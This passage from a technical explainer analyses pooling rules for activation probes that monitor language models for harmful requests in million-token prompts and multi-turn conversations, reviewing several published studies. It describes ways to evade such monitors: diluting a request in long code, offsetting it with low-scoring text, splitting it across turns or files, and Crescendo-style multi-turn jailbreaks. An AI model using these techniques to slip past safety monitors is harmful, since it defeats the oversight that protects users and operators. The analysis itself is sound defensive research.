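(403 × 8 − 9) / (403 + 9) ≈ 7.8

The averaging then has almost no effect, and the false alarm returns. A logit only 0.12 higher is enough to bring this window above 0. The window protects against a stray token only if the probe has learned not to give such tokens extra attention. It may not have learned this, because the features that make a harmless word look harmful may also attract attention.

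Attention can also make the window more sensitive to real attacks. A plain average may miss a harmful request in which one decisive word is surrounded by ordinary ones, while an attention-weighted average can flag it. But the design cannot distinguish that word from a harmless stray token with the same value and logit.

### The design found by AlphaEvolve

Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score well. Starting from a simple attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the search, it rediscovered MultiMax, but with learned weights for the heads instead of a plain sum.

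The final design normalises each activation and passes it through a small network to get a vector h_j. It then computes

V_j = (P h_j) ⊙ softplus(G h_j)

final score = u · [max over j of V_j ; −min over j of V_j]

P, G and u contain learned weights, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is always positive, so it acts as a gate that can shrink or enlarge an entry of P h_j without changing its sign. The probe takes the maximum and minimum of each entry over all tokens, reverses the sign of the minima, and combines the two sets using the weights in u. During training, one penalty limits the size of the weights and another discourages duplicate directions in P.

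Suppose there is one entry, P h_j equals the token score, and the output weights are 1 for the maximum and −1 for the negated minimum. If every gate is 1, the stray token gives a final score of 8 − 1 = 7. If the stray token's gate is 0.02, its value falls from 8 to 0.16 and the final score is 0.16 − 1 = −0.84. The gate can therefore remove a false alarm, but only if the probe has learned to recognise that kind of token.

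With these output weights, the minimum could also offset some of the effect of length. If harmless scores are independent and normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, their maximum is typically about 2.2 in 1,000 tokens and 3.8 in 900,000. The minimum falls from about −4.2 to −5.8 over the same range, so the two changes cancel and the final score is −2 at both lengths. However, an attacker could add text with an unusually low score to offset a harmful passage. Whether a trained probe behaves this way depends on the weights it has learned.

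The probe trains on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to choose between designs. The probe's success on long inputs is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than if the search had used only short prompts.

The following table applies the rules to one stray token. The last column shows how many adjacent tokens scoring +8 would trigger a flag at a threshold of 0.

| Pooling rule | Score with one stray token | Adjacent tokens needed for a flag |
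|---|---|---|
| MultiMax, one head | 8 | 1 |
| EMA of raw scores, α = 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Rolling mean, 10 tokens | −0.1 | 2 |
| Rolling mean, 40 tokens | −0.8 | 5 |
| Rolling attention, 10 tokens, equal logits | −0.1 | 2 |
| Rolling attention, 10 tokens, logit gap of 6 | 7.8 | 1 |
| AlphaEvolve design, gates at 1, output weights 1 and −1 | 7 | 1 |

The choice of rule matters much less on ordinary text. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news, using a Gemma model. The attention, MultiMax, rolling-means and AlphaEvolve probes all had median AUROCs between about 0.97 and 0.98, and the plain attention probe was among the best. A developer who tested only on short inputs would therefore see little reason to prefer the rules designed for long ones.

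### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* score unfinished answers, but their training labels apply to complete exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues changed ordinary training in two ways to deal with this mismatch.

They first average the raw token scores z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

In the invented example, this averaging reduces the stray token's score to −0.44. Because the averaging happens during training, the probe learns to produce high scores over several consecutive tokens. The 2025 EMA probe's training did not specifically encourage this.

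They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently considers the text:

loss = Σ_t w_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the label of the whole exchange, and the temperature τ is 1. Positions with high scores dominate the loss.

Suppose a conversation has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions and is harmful only at the third. The losses at those positions are about 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. Their equal average is 2.70, and training on it would raise the probe's scores on the harmless opening. The weighted loss puts 99.8% of the weight on the third position and comes to 0.06, so the scores on the opening can stay low.

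If an exchange with the same three scores is harmless, the 3 is a false alarm, and the loss is 1.03 with equal weights and 3.04 with the new weights. The higher loss suits a system that can stop an answer after a single flag, because one false alarm can then do as much damage as several. Weighting by absolute size would not work, because the two correct scores of −4 in the harmful exchange would get the most weight.

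McKenzie and colleagues' softmax probe uses similar weights to combine token scores into one score for the whole input. The probe described here uses the weights only in its training loss. In use, it scores every token, and any score above the threshold can trigger a flag.

Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most. The combination also did better than two losses based on the highest score so far, one of which trains the probe through only the highest-scoring position. Windows of around 16 tokens gave the best results, and much shorter and much longer ones did worse.

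These attacks came from a fixed collection, and the researchers cut all exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. The results support smoothing over short windows, but the researchers didn't test it at the lengths of the DeepMind prompts.

When the probe is in use, an EMA replaces the window because it needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores. An EMA with α = 2/17 cancels as much independent noise as a 16-token window, but it gives the newest token nearly twice the weight. With that α, the stray token would give a pooled score of +0.06 instead of −0.44. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with an EMA, so we don't know how this mismatch affects their probes.

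### Updating an attention probe one token at a time

An attention probe may seem unsuitable for scoring an answer as it grows, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe doesn't have to recompute them. After n tokens, one head has the score

A_n = (e^(a_1) · v_1 + … + e^(a_n) · v_n) / Z_n, with Z_n = e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_n)

The numerator equals Z_n · A_n. When the next token arrives, the probe therefore only has to add one term to it and one to the denominator:

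Z_(n+1) = Z_n + e^(a_(n+1))

A_(n+1) = (Z_n · A_n + e^(a_(n+1)) · v_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1)

Writing β for the new token's share of the total weight, e^(a_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1), and using Z_n / Z_(n+1) = 1 − β, this becomes

A_(n+1) = A_n + β · (v_(n+1) − A_n)

The probe can discard each activation after this step. It keeps two numbers per head, and the work per token stays the same regardless of the text's length.

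Suppose nine ordinary tokens have values of −1 and logits of 0, so that A_9 = −1 and Z_9 = 9. The stray token comes next, with a value of 8 and a logit of 6. Z rises to about 412, β is 0.978, and the new score is −1 + 0.978 × 9 = 7.8, which matches the result for the ten-token window. One more ordinary token has a β of 0.002 and lowers the score to 7.78.

The update has the same form as an EMA, except that β varies from token to token while α is fixed. An EMA with α at 0.5 loses most of the stray token's effect within three tokens, while the attention probe retains that effect for thousands of tokens. The growing total also makes the probe slow to respond to new tokens. For example, after 900,000 ordinary tokens, a harmful token with a logit of 6 has a β of about 0.0004.

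In practice Z can become too large to store, because e^89 already exceeds the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers. Kramár and colleagues store its logarithm ℓ instead and update it with

ℓ_(n+1) = m + ln(e^(ℓ_n − m) + e^(a_(n+1) − m))

where m is the larger of ℓ_n and a_(n+1). Neither exponent is then above zero, so the calculation cannot overflow. The new token's share is β = e^(a_(n+1) − ℓ_(n+1)).

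The other rules also take little compute and memory to update. MultiMax needs one running maximum per head, while the rolling-means attention probe keeps the values and logits of the last ten tokens and its highest window score so far. These maxima never fall, so an input that has crossed the threshold stays flagged, whereas a plain attention score can fall back below the threshold as harmless text follows. An operator who reads only the final attention score could therefore miss a harmful request at the start of a long prompt, but could catch it by checking the score throughout.

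## Long-context tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published tests of many of these pooling rules on prompts of around a million tokens, close to Gemini's input limit. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With one exception, the researchers trained the probes without any long prompts, so the results show how well each rule works on prompts much longer than those used in training.

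### How the researchers built the prompts

The training set has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that escalate into an attack. (The researchers also mark hard negatives as training data, but their count has no separate entry for them.)

To build the long harmless prompts, the researchers took coding questions from real user traffic, removed personal information, and asked Gemini to name public code repositories related to each question. They then added code from the repositories with permissive licences, up to a limit of 1,040,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request before, after or within the code. Both kinds of prompt consist almost entirely of code, so a probe can't tell them apart by length or by the presence of code.

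The test data include no long hard negatives, such as a security firm's codebase with a legitimate question about it, so the false alarm rates on long inputs are probably lower than such a firm would see. On short prompts, the rolling-means attention probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.71% of hard negatives.

### Choosing a seed and a threshold

Training starts from random weights set by a seed, so each seed produces a slightly different probe. For each design, the researchers trained probes with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest weighted error on a separate validation set. They chose the threshold that minimised the same error.

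Picking the best seed this way lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 points for the median design. The choice of design mattered more. With a typical seed, the weighted test error was 2.7% for the rolling-means attention probe and 6.4% for the mean-pooled probe. Validation on short prompts also can't identify which seeds work on long ones. The seed chosen for the EMA probe had a test error of 8.6%, while the best of its 100 seeds had 4.7%.

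The printed totals match our arithmetic only if the researchers averaged the error rates within each group (ordinary prompts, attacks and hard negatives) and then weighted the three averages by 50, 5 and 2. Since there are two sets of ordinary prompts and five sets of attacks, one extra percentage point of false alarms on long code adds 0.44 points to the total, while one extra point of missed long attacks adds less than 0.02.

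The total therefore barely reflects missed long attacks. The mean-pooled probe misses nearly every long attack, yet its total of 6.18% is better than the EMA probe's 8.63%.

### Misses and false alarms

Version 4 of the paper gives these error rates:

| Probe or classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
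| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| EMA | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Rolling-means attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

On short attacks, the miss rates lie within about five points of each other. On long attacks they range from 1% to 99%.

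The mean-pooled probe flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished them at its threshold. The attention probe did somewhat better, flagging 12% of the long attacks with no false alarms.

When Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax, they write that the attention probe "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it raises too many false alarms. But in their results the probe fails by missing attacks, and a few lines later they credit MultiMax with preventing dilution, which matches those results. The remark about overtriggering is therefore probably a slip.

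The EMA probe has the opposite problem. It flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.01% of short ones, as we would expect from a rule that takes a maximum over all tokens, since long prompts have many more of them. MultiMax also flags too many long harmless prompts. The standard version missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82.14%.

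The rolling-means attention probe and the AlphaEvolve design keep both error rates low, but even a 1.23% false alarm rate is high when almost all traffic is harmless.

For the last row, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the whole prompt with instructions to classify it. The model returns a verdict, so there is no threshold to choose. They tried eight other wordings of the instructions, and none reduced both kinds of error. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks (13.42%) than of short ones. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks but only 11.37% of short ones.

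Diluted attention inside the model might explain Flash-Lite's failure. Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guardrail models and found that the attention lost by the unsafe passage went to the surrounding filler, not to the system prompt or other fixed parts of the input. In their control, where the unsafe sample filled the whole input, the sample received more attention at the longest length than at the shortest. Kramár and colleagues did not measure attention inside Flash-Lite, so this explanation is only plausible.

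### Whether the harm is still readable in the activations

A probe could miss a long attack because the activations of the harmful request no longer look harmful once the model has processed it alongside a million tokens of code. It could also miss the attack because the pooling rule loses the signal, even though the activations still look harmful. The results mostly support the second explanation.

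The clearest comparison is between the mean-pooled probe and the EMA probe, which are trained the same way and differ only in their pooling rule. Switching to the EMA reduced the share of missed long attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%. Part of this gain comes from flagging more prompts overall, since the EMA probe also flags more harmless ones. But it flags 98% of attacks and 14% of harmless prompts, so the activations must hold a usable signal.

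The plain attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks and raised no false alarms on long prompts. Using the maximum, the version of MultiMax trained with attention weights missed no attacks, but its false alarm rate on long prompts was 43.97%. Although that rate makes the probe useless in practice, its results show that the attacks the attention probe missed contained at least some tokens with high scores.

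The attention probe trained on long inputs uses the same formula as the plain one and missed only 1.34% of long attacks. As the earlier calculation suggested, a weighted average can detect a short request among a million tokens if training concentrates the weights enough.

These results are good evidence that the harm remains readable and that pooling causes most of the loss, but there are several reasons for caution.

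The researchers report each probe's errors only at the threshold chosen on short prompts. Some misses may therefore occur because scores fall on long prompts, even if attacks still score higher than harmless prompts. The plain attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught many more attacks with few false alarms. The researchers don't report the AUROC on long prompts, which would show how well the probes still separate attacks from harmless prompts.

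*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) does use the same measure, AUC, but for a different task. It compares ways of detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, from the model's internal states. The maximum beat the mean for all three models at both limits on answer length, 256 and 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit widened the gap from 8.1 to 12.1 points for Mistral-Nemo and from 2.8 to 4.6 points for a model with 70 billion parameters. The gap hardly changed for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose answers grew less. So the mean can lose ranking information as text gets longer, as well as shift the scores. However, these answers were only about a thousandth as long as the Gemini prompts.

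Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so a request at the start of a prompt has the same activations whether a million tokens of code follow it or none. Catching such a request therefore doesn't show whether a probe can still read activations late in a long input. The researchers don't break down their results by position.

If a third of the long attacks had the request at the start, and all of the rolling-means attention probe's misses were among the others, the probe would have missed about 4.5% of the others, which is still a low rate. The conclusion would be doubtful only if attacks with the request at the start made up most of the test set.

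For harmless prompts, Gemini chose code repositories related to the user's question. If the researchers did the same for attacks, a request to write malware may have been placed among repositories of security tools and exploits. A probe could then flag the prompt because of the code rather than the request. The mean-pooled probe flagged almost none of these prompts, so the code as a whole can't have looked very harmful, but a few suspicious lines are enough to trigger a probe that uses the highest score.

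A simple control would be to delete the harmful request from each long attack and run the probes again. If the rolling-means attention probe still flagged most of the prompts, its low miss rate would be much weaker evidence that it detects harmful requests. The researchers don't describe such a test, which we think is the most serious gap in the argument.

Every long attack contains a complete harmful request in one place, which suits a probe that searches ten tokens at a time. We can't infer from these results how well the probe would perform if someone spread the parts of a request over several files.

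The rolling-means attention probe missed 8.58% of short attacks and only 3.03% of long ones, but this doesn't show that length makes attacks easier to detect. The long prompts use a different set of requests, which may be more blatant. A prompt's maximum score also tends to rise with length, so some long attacks may cross the threshold because of a stray high score elsewhere in the code.

### The cost of training on long prompts

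Even if long training examples solve the problem, they are hard to use because their activations take up so much memory. Suppose each token's activation has 4,000 entries of two bytes each (an invented size, since Google does not publish the real one). A 500-token prompt then takes 4 megabytes, a million-token prompt takes 8 gigabytes, and a thousand prompts of that length take 8 terabytes.

The short prompts' activations are small enough to load once and use in full at every training step. With long prompts, the training program has to work in small batches and keep moving activations between the accelerator chips and the host machines' memory. The researchers wrote a data loader that made about five times better use of the chips. They also rotated between datasets so that no stretch of training used only one kind of prompt. They put the overall increase in training cost at 22 times.

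They argue that better designs make training on long examples unnecessary, because the AlphaEvolve design reaches a total error of 2.53% without it, compared with 2.38% for the long-trained attention probe. The totals support this. But the paper doesn't report how much money or computing time training takes, and a short-prompt probe needs little of either. Multiplying that small amount by 22 may be reasonable for the one probe a company deploys. It is much harder to justify for a hundred seeds of every design, or for an automated search through 2,500 designs.

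### How many test prompts the error rates rest on

An appendix to the paper lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but by our arithmetic, half of the 16 long-attack miss rates in the main results are impossible with that number. For example, the miss rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is printed as 6.06%, but 104 misses out of 1,718 would give 6.05% and 105 would give 6.11%. With 231 prompts, 14 misses give 6.06%, and 15 of the 16 rates fit.

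A filter probably explains the smaller set. Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 long attacks and excluded 1,711 that contained requests matching the short training data, since a probe might do well on these just by recognising requests from its training data. This left 436 attacks. The paper doesn't explain why the printed rates fit a set of 231 instead.

With 231 prompts, the differences between the better methods are small in absolute terms.

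| Method | Long attacks missed, out of 231 | Approximate 95% range for the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling-means attention | 7 | 1.5% to 6.1% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 11 | 2.7% to 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 14 | 3.6% to 9.9% |

The ranges overlap a good deal. They assume the prompts are independent, and would be wider if several prompts contain the same harmful request at different positions. The plain attention probe missed 203 of 231, far too many to be due to chance.

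The long-trained attention probe is the exception to the pattern. Its miss rate of 1.34% doesn't fit 231 prompts, where 3 misses would be 1.30%, but it does fit 23 misses out of 1,718. Its false alarm rate of 1.17% doesn't fit the 812 long harmless prompts either, although every other probe's rate does. According to the paper's list of contributions, one researcher ran all the final probe evaluations except those for this probe. It may therefore have had a different test set, perhaps the unfiltered one, in which about 80% of the requests would also have been in the short training data. That overlap would make the 1.34% miss rate too low. The probe clearly works on long prompts, but its small lead over the rolling-means attention probe isn't reliable.

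### Statistical comparisons between designs

To compare two designs, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the 100 seeds of each, picked the seed with the lowest validation error from each sample, and counted how often one design had the lower total test error. The rolling-means attention probe beat the mean-pooled and EMA probes in every sample, the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% and MultiMax in more than 99.9%.

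The three best designs performed too similarly to rank. The rolling-means attention probe beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of samples and beat a variant of itself that switches to MultiMax after training in 48%. The researchers describe all three as significantly better than every baseline, but the figure for the MultiMax variant against plain attention is only "greater than 0.91", below the usual 95%.

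This procedure accounts for variation between seeds but not for the small number of test prompts, so it overstates how certain the ranking is. It also compares total errors, which combine nine kinds of test data. Errors outside the two long sets contribute about 2.0 points to the total for both the plain attention probe and the rolling-means attention probe. Nearly all of the difference between their totals, 3.53% and 2.64%, therefore comes from long prompts.

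### The same designs under a different error weighting

The researchers originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the lower weight led to extremely high miss rates. They report both sets of results.

| Probe | Long attacks missed, weight 5 | Long attacks missed, weight 1 | Long harmless flagged, weight 5 | Long harmless flagged, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled | 99.13% | 100.00% | 0.5% | 0.00% |
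| Attention | 87.88% | 92.21% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| EMA | 1.73% | 4.76% | 13.55% | 4.19% |
| Rolling-means attention | 3.03% | 9.96% | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Rolling-means attention, MultiMax in use | 1.73% | 4.76% | 1.85% | 0.49% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.76% | 30.30% | 1.72% | 0.25% |

The main finding holds under both weightings. The mean-pooled and attention probes miss most long attacks, and the designs built around a maximum catch most of them. The low miss rates of the best designs vary more with the weighting. The AlphaEvolve design goes from missing one long attack in 21 to almost one in three. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms should expect results closer to those for weight 1.

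One rolling-means attention probe, with 20 heads and MultiMax, flagged 6.53% of long harmless prompts under the first weighting and 19.33% under the second, which penalises false alarms more heavily. Raising a given probe's threshold can never add false alarms, so the second weighting must have selected a different seed, not just a stricter threshold. The same may have happened with other designs, including AlphaEvolve's.

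A single total can also be very misleading. With a weight of 1, the plain attention probe has a total error of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it misses 92% of long attacks.

### What AlphaEvolve's search had seen

Kramár and colleagues describe the AlphaEvolve design as trained exclusively on short prompts. Its weights were trained that way, but the search that produced the design also used long prompts, and the paper gives two accounts of how. According to the main text, the search used validation errors from all the datasets except jailbreaks and long harmless prompts. According to an appendix, it also used the false alarm rate on long prompts, and it scored each candidate by its worst weighted error. False alarms were weighted 200 on short ordinary prompts, 40 on long prompts, and 6.7 on harmless security questions, while missed attacks, short or long, were weighted 4.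 Both accounts imply that catching long attacks helped a design survive the search.

The researchers reply that the design also did well on other data with a different model, which suggests to them that the search didn't significantly contaminate the results. But that test had no long prompts, so it can't show whether the design would handle long inputs as well if the search had never used them. The rolling-means attention probe is stronger evidence for generalising from short to long inputs, because people designed it and it did about equally well.

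Even that evidence isn't fully independent, because the researchers built the probe using what they had learned from MultiMax, which they had adopted for its results on long prompts. They also chose this probe as their preferred one after seeing the test results, partly because its results varied less between seeds. New long prompts, with repositories and requests not used in the project, would test both designs more fairly.

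### A check on Gemma 2 without a change in length

The check on public datasets used the open model Gemma 2 9B. The training and test examples came from the same source, so the check didn't test the probes on inputs longer than those in training. The paper mentions 12 datasets but reports results for nine.

Across those nine, the median AUROC was 0.983 for both the plain attention probe and the AlphaEvolve design, and 0.979 for the rolling-means attention probe. The paper's text gives a slightly lower median, 0.975, for each of the first two, perhaps because it includes the three missing datasets. By either set of medians, the plain attention probe does as well as any design, so its failure on long prompts is not a sign that it is weak in general.

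The ten-token window may slightly reduce accuracy on ordinary text. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the attention probe reached 0.94 and the rolling-means attention probe 0.91. Whether an action is wrong often depends on several parts of a description, and a short window can't combine them. The difference is small, and there is almost none on most of the other datasets.

A separate comparison is less favourable to attention probes. In EleutherAI's blog post *attention probes*, even a single attention head did better than mean pooling on a collection of tasks called Neurons In A Haystack, but probes with eight heads were not clearly better than a probe on the last token alone. A simple rule like this may be good enough for inputs similar to those in training.

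The Gemma results also cast some doubt on the linear-probe results in the Gemini tests. The researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 on Gemma, while ordinary logistic regression, an equally simple classifier, reached 0.951. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. If the same settings weakened the linear probes on Gemini, better training might bring an EMA probe's false-alarm rate on long prompts below 13.55%, but it would not fix the mean-pooled probe, whose problem is dilution.

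## Harmful intent spread over several turns or passages

Every long attack in the Gemini tests contains a complete harmful request, so a probe that scores the right ten tokens can detect it. An attacker can also split a request into parts that are harmless on their own and place them in different messages or files. Using the highest score in the text doesn't help in that case, because no single part should score high.

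### Why scoring each part separately fails

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which company runs the payroll at a certain hospital, then asks what that company's password-reset emails look like, and finally writes, "Now write one in that style to the nurses." Together, these messages are a request for a phishing email, a fake message meant to steal passwords. But a new employee could ask the first two questions to check whether an email is genuine, and another user could send the same third message after asking about thank-you cards from patients.

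Suppose a monitor scores each message separately and flags the conversation if the highest score exceeds a threshold. To catch the phishing request, it has to score at least one of the three messages above the threshold. It then also flags the harmless conversation that contains the same message, however good the probe is and wherever the threshold is set.

Averaging the separate scores fails too. Suppose the user asks about both reset emails and thank-you cards before sending the last message. "That style" then refers to whichever they asked about second, so the user is asking for a phishing email if the question about reset emails came second, but the request is harmless if the question about cards did. Both conversations contain the same messages, so any rule that ignores their order gives them the same score.

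Cutting a document into pieces has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues' guardrails found many more buried passages when given 256-word pieces one at a time, but this method would miss a request whose parts fall in different pieces.

### Scoring the conversation as it grows

A probe can avoid the problem because the activations it reads already depend on earlier text. A sensible reply to the last message depends on what "that style" refers to, so the language model's attention layers carry information about the reset emails into that message's activations. The table gives invented scores for the phishing conversation, with the threshold at 0.

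| What the user's message asks for | Scored separately | Scored with everything before it |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the payroll company | −3 | −3 |
| A description of its reset emails | −2 | −1 |
| An email in that style to the nurses | −2 | +4 |

After the question about thank-you cards, the same last message might still score −2, so the probe can distinguish the two conversations.

The pooling rule still matters because a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the first two messages keep their low scores after the last one arrives. For example, suppose a conversation has 600 tokens, most of them in the chatbot's answers, and the last message has 12. If those 12 tokens score +4 and the rest score −2, the mean is −1.88 and a mean-pooled probe misses the attack. A rolling-means probe with a ten-token window catches it. The window limits which scores the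 probe averages, but each of those scores can reflect the whole conversation.

This only works if the model combines the parts and represents the result in a way the probe has learned to recognise. Neither is certain. The model can work out that "one" means a reset email without its activations moving in the direction the probe associates with harm. A user can also ask the questions in separate conversations. Then no activation depends on all of them, so no probe can detect the combination.

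### The Gemini test on escalating conversations

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on the synthetic conversations that escalate into an attack and on the matching security conversations that stay harmless. The last column below is the share of attacks flagged minus the share of harmless conversations flagged. A method that reacted only to the topic of security would score about zero there.

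| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Difference in flag rates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 63.32% | 8.20% | 28 |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 3.28% | 61 |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 26.25% | 11.48% | 62 |
| EMA probe | 5.41% | 75.41% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 13.51% | 19.67% | 67 |

The rolling-means attention probe separates the two kinds of conversation hardly better than the plain attention probe, although on long prompts it missed 3% of attacks and the plain probe missed 88%. A design that solves dilution helps little with escalating conversations, which suggests that dilution is not the main difficulty in them. Training on long prompts didn't remove the difficulty either, and the attention probe trained that way still missed 29.34% of attacks in escalating conversations.

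All the methods in the table except the EMA probe missed a larger share of these attacks than of short ones. The rolling-means attention probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% on short attacks to 26.25% on these. Flash's rose from the same 8.58% to only 13.51%, partly because it flagged more conversations of both kinds.

One likely cause is the training data, which includes only 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues also made the harmless training conversations by joining single-turn ones together, so these may not develop gradually as the attacks do, and a probe could learn to recognise that difference instead of malicious intent. They conclude that broad generalisation needs diverse training data as well as a good design, and say their work doesn't fully solve the multi-turn problem. They don't report results for a probe trained on many more conversations, which would show how much of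 the gap comes from the data.

The test set is also small. By our arithmetic, the false alarm rates are consistent with a total of only 61 harmless conversations, of which the five methods flagged 5, 2, 7, 46 and 12, in the order of the table. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is 1% to 11% for the attention probe and 6% to 22% for the rolling-means attention probe, so their order could easily change with new conversations. The miss rates are consistent with a total of 259 attacks, although an appendix lists 320.

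A more basic limitation is that the attacks end in explicit malice, so a monitor that read only the last message might catch many of them. If so, the test is closer to finding a harmful passage buried among harmless ones than to recognizing harm that emerges only when harmless parts are combined. Scoring the last message with and without the earlier ones would settle this, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

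### Intent or the topic of security

The EMA probe catches nearly all the attacks but also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations. At its chosen threshold, it mostly detects discussion of security.

Part of this may be due to conversation length. The EMA probe flagged 16.78% of short harmless security questions. If every turn of a conversation carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one flag would reach 75% after about eight turns. The paper doesn't give the number of turns, and turns on one topic aren't independent, so this only shows that ordinary false alarms could add up to a rate this high.

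Nor does the result prove that the token scores contain no information about intent, since the researchers again report errors at only one threshold.

It's also unclear what score a probe should give halfway through a conversation. *TRACE* (2026), which evaluates adversarial conversations with several turns, uses a rating scale that separates sensitive but benign conversations from those with a "harmful direction" that have not yet become harmful. In the second kind, the pattern of turns shows where the user is heading, but a helpful answer to the current message would still be harmless. Both kinds may concern the same subject, so the topic isn't enough to tell them apart.

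Sometimes even the pattern across turns doesn't show whether the intent is harmful. An attacker and a security student may write identical messages for three turns and differ only in the fourth. Until then, any probe has to give both the same score. The Gemini test scores finished inputs, and Kramár and colleagues did not study whether a method could flag a model's output partway through.

### How activations change from turn to turn

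A probe's ability to combine the parts of a harmful request depends on how activations change as a conversation grows. Two studies appear to disagree about how they change.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined Crescendo, an attack that asks innocuous questions and builds on the model's own answers. In one example, the user asks how the Finns defended themselves in the Winter War, then asks about homemade defences and Molotov cocktails, and finally asks how the Finns made "them", without naming a weapon.

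Researchers at Microsoft trained probes on the activations of a model's answers, using 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompt-answer pairs. On single-turn examples held back from training, the probes classified at least 99.7% of tokens correctly. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final answer fixed while varying how many earlier turns the model received. As the researchers added turns, the probes generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first added turn.

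Here the earlier messages lowered the score of a harmful answer, whereas in the invented example they raised the score of the last message. Joining the history into a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect comes from the conversation's content rather than its division into turns.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that harm becomes easier to detect as an attack proceeds. They used three automated attack methods, including Crescendo, on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a direction for harm from the activation x of the last token in the user's message:

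v = average x for harmful goals − average x for harmless goals

The score of a new conversation is then v · x. To keep v from capturing subject matter, the researchers used 100 harmful goals paired with harmless goals on the same topics. They tested v on 100 other goals, half of them harmful. The AUROC was higher in the middle and late turns than in the early ones. It was generally highest when the model had the full conversation, and lower when they removed the history or joined it into one message. The last message alone therefore does not contain all the usable information.

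Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored the model's answer, while Husieva and Alvarez scored the end of the user's message. More importantly, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single turns, while Husieva and Alvarez also computed directions from the final turns of whole conversations. Those directions gave the highest AUROCs, and directions from single prompts were less reliable. A plausible explanation is that the activations represent the accumulated harm, but a probe trained on short prompts often fails to detect it. That would fit the Gemini results, where the probes were trained on very few conversations.

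The evidence for this reading is limited. One study used five conversations. In the other, attack software wrote the harmful conversations while the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so a direction may partly capture the style of an attack. Husieva and Alvarez also suggest that later turns may state the harmful aim more openly, which would raise the AUROC even if harmless parts were not being combined.

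A probe trained on one kind of attack may not work as well on others. The probe directions learned from the three attack methods had low to moderate similarity, and each usually worked best on the method it came from. Transfer was weakest to and from X-Teaming, in which several cooperating agents plan the attack in advance.

*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) proposes tracking activation velocity, the cumulative drift of the activations towards a violation over a conversation. Its probes look for attempts to make an agent disclose private information to the wrong person. If a probe's scores over four turns are −4, −3, −2 and −1, none crosses a threshold of 0, but the scores have moved 3 points in the harmful direction. Das and Fioretto report that this signal helps detect both gradual steering and requests divided into harmless questions. The signal could also rise when someone chats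 about the weather before asking a legitimate medical question, so harmless conversations that change subject would be an important test.

### Separate messages compared with the whole history

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, directly compared the two ways of scoring a conversation. Their detector, GradSafe, pairs the input with an answer that begins "Sure", computes the gradient (how the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely), and measures how similar this gradient is to the one for known unsafe prompts. Although GradSafe isn't an activation probe, its user also has to choose how much of the conversation to score at once.

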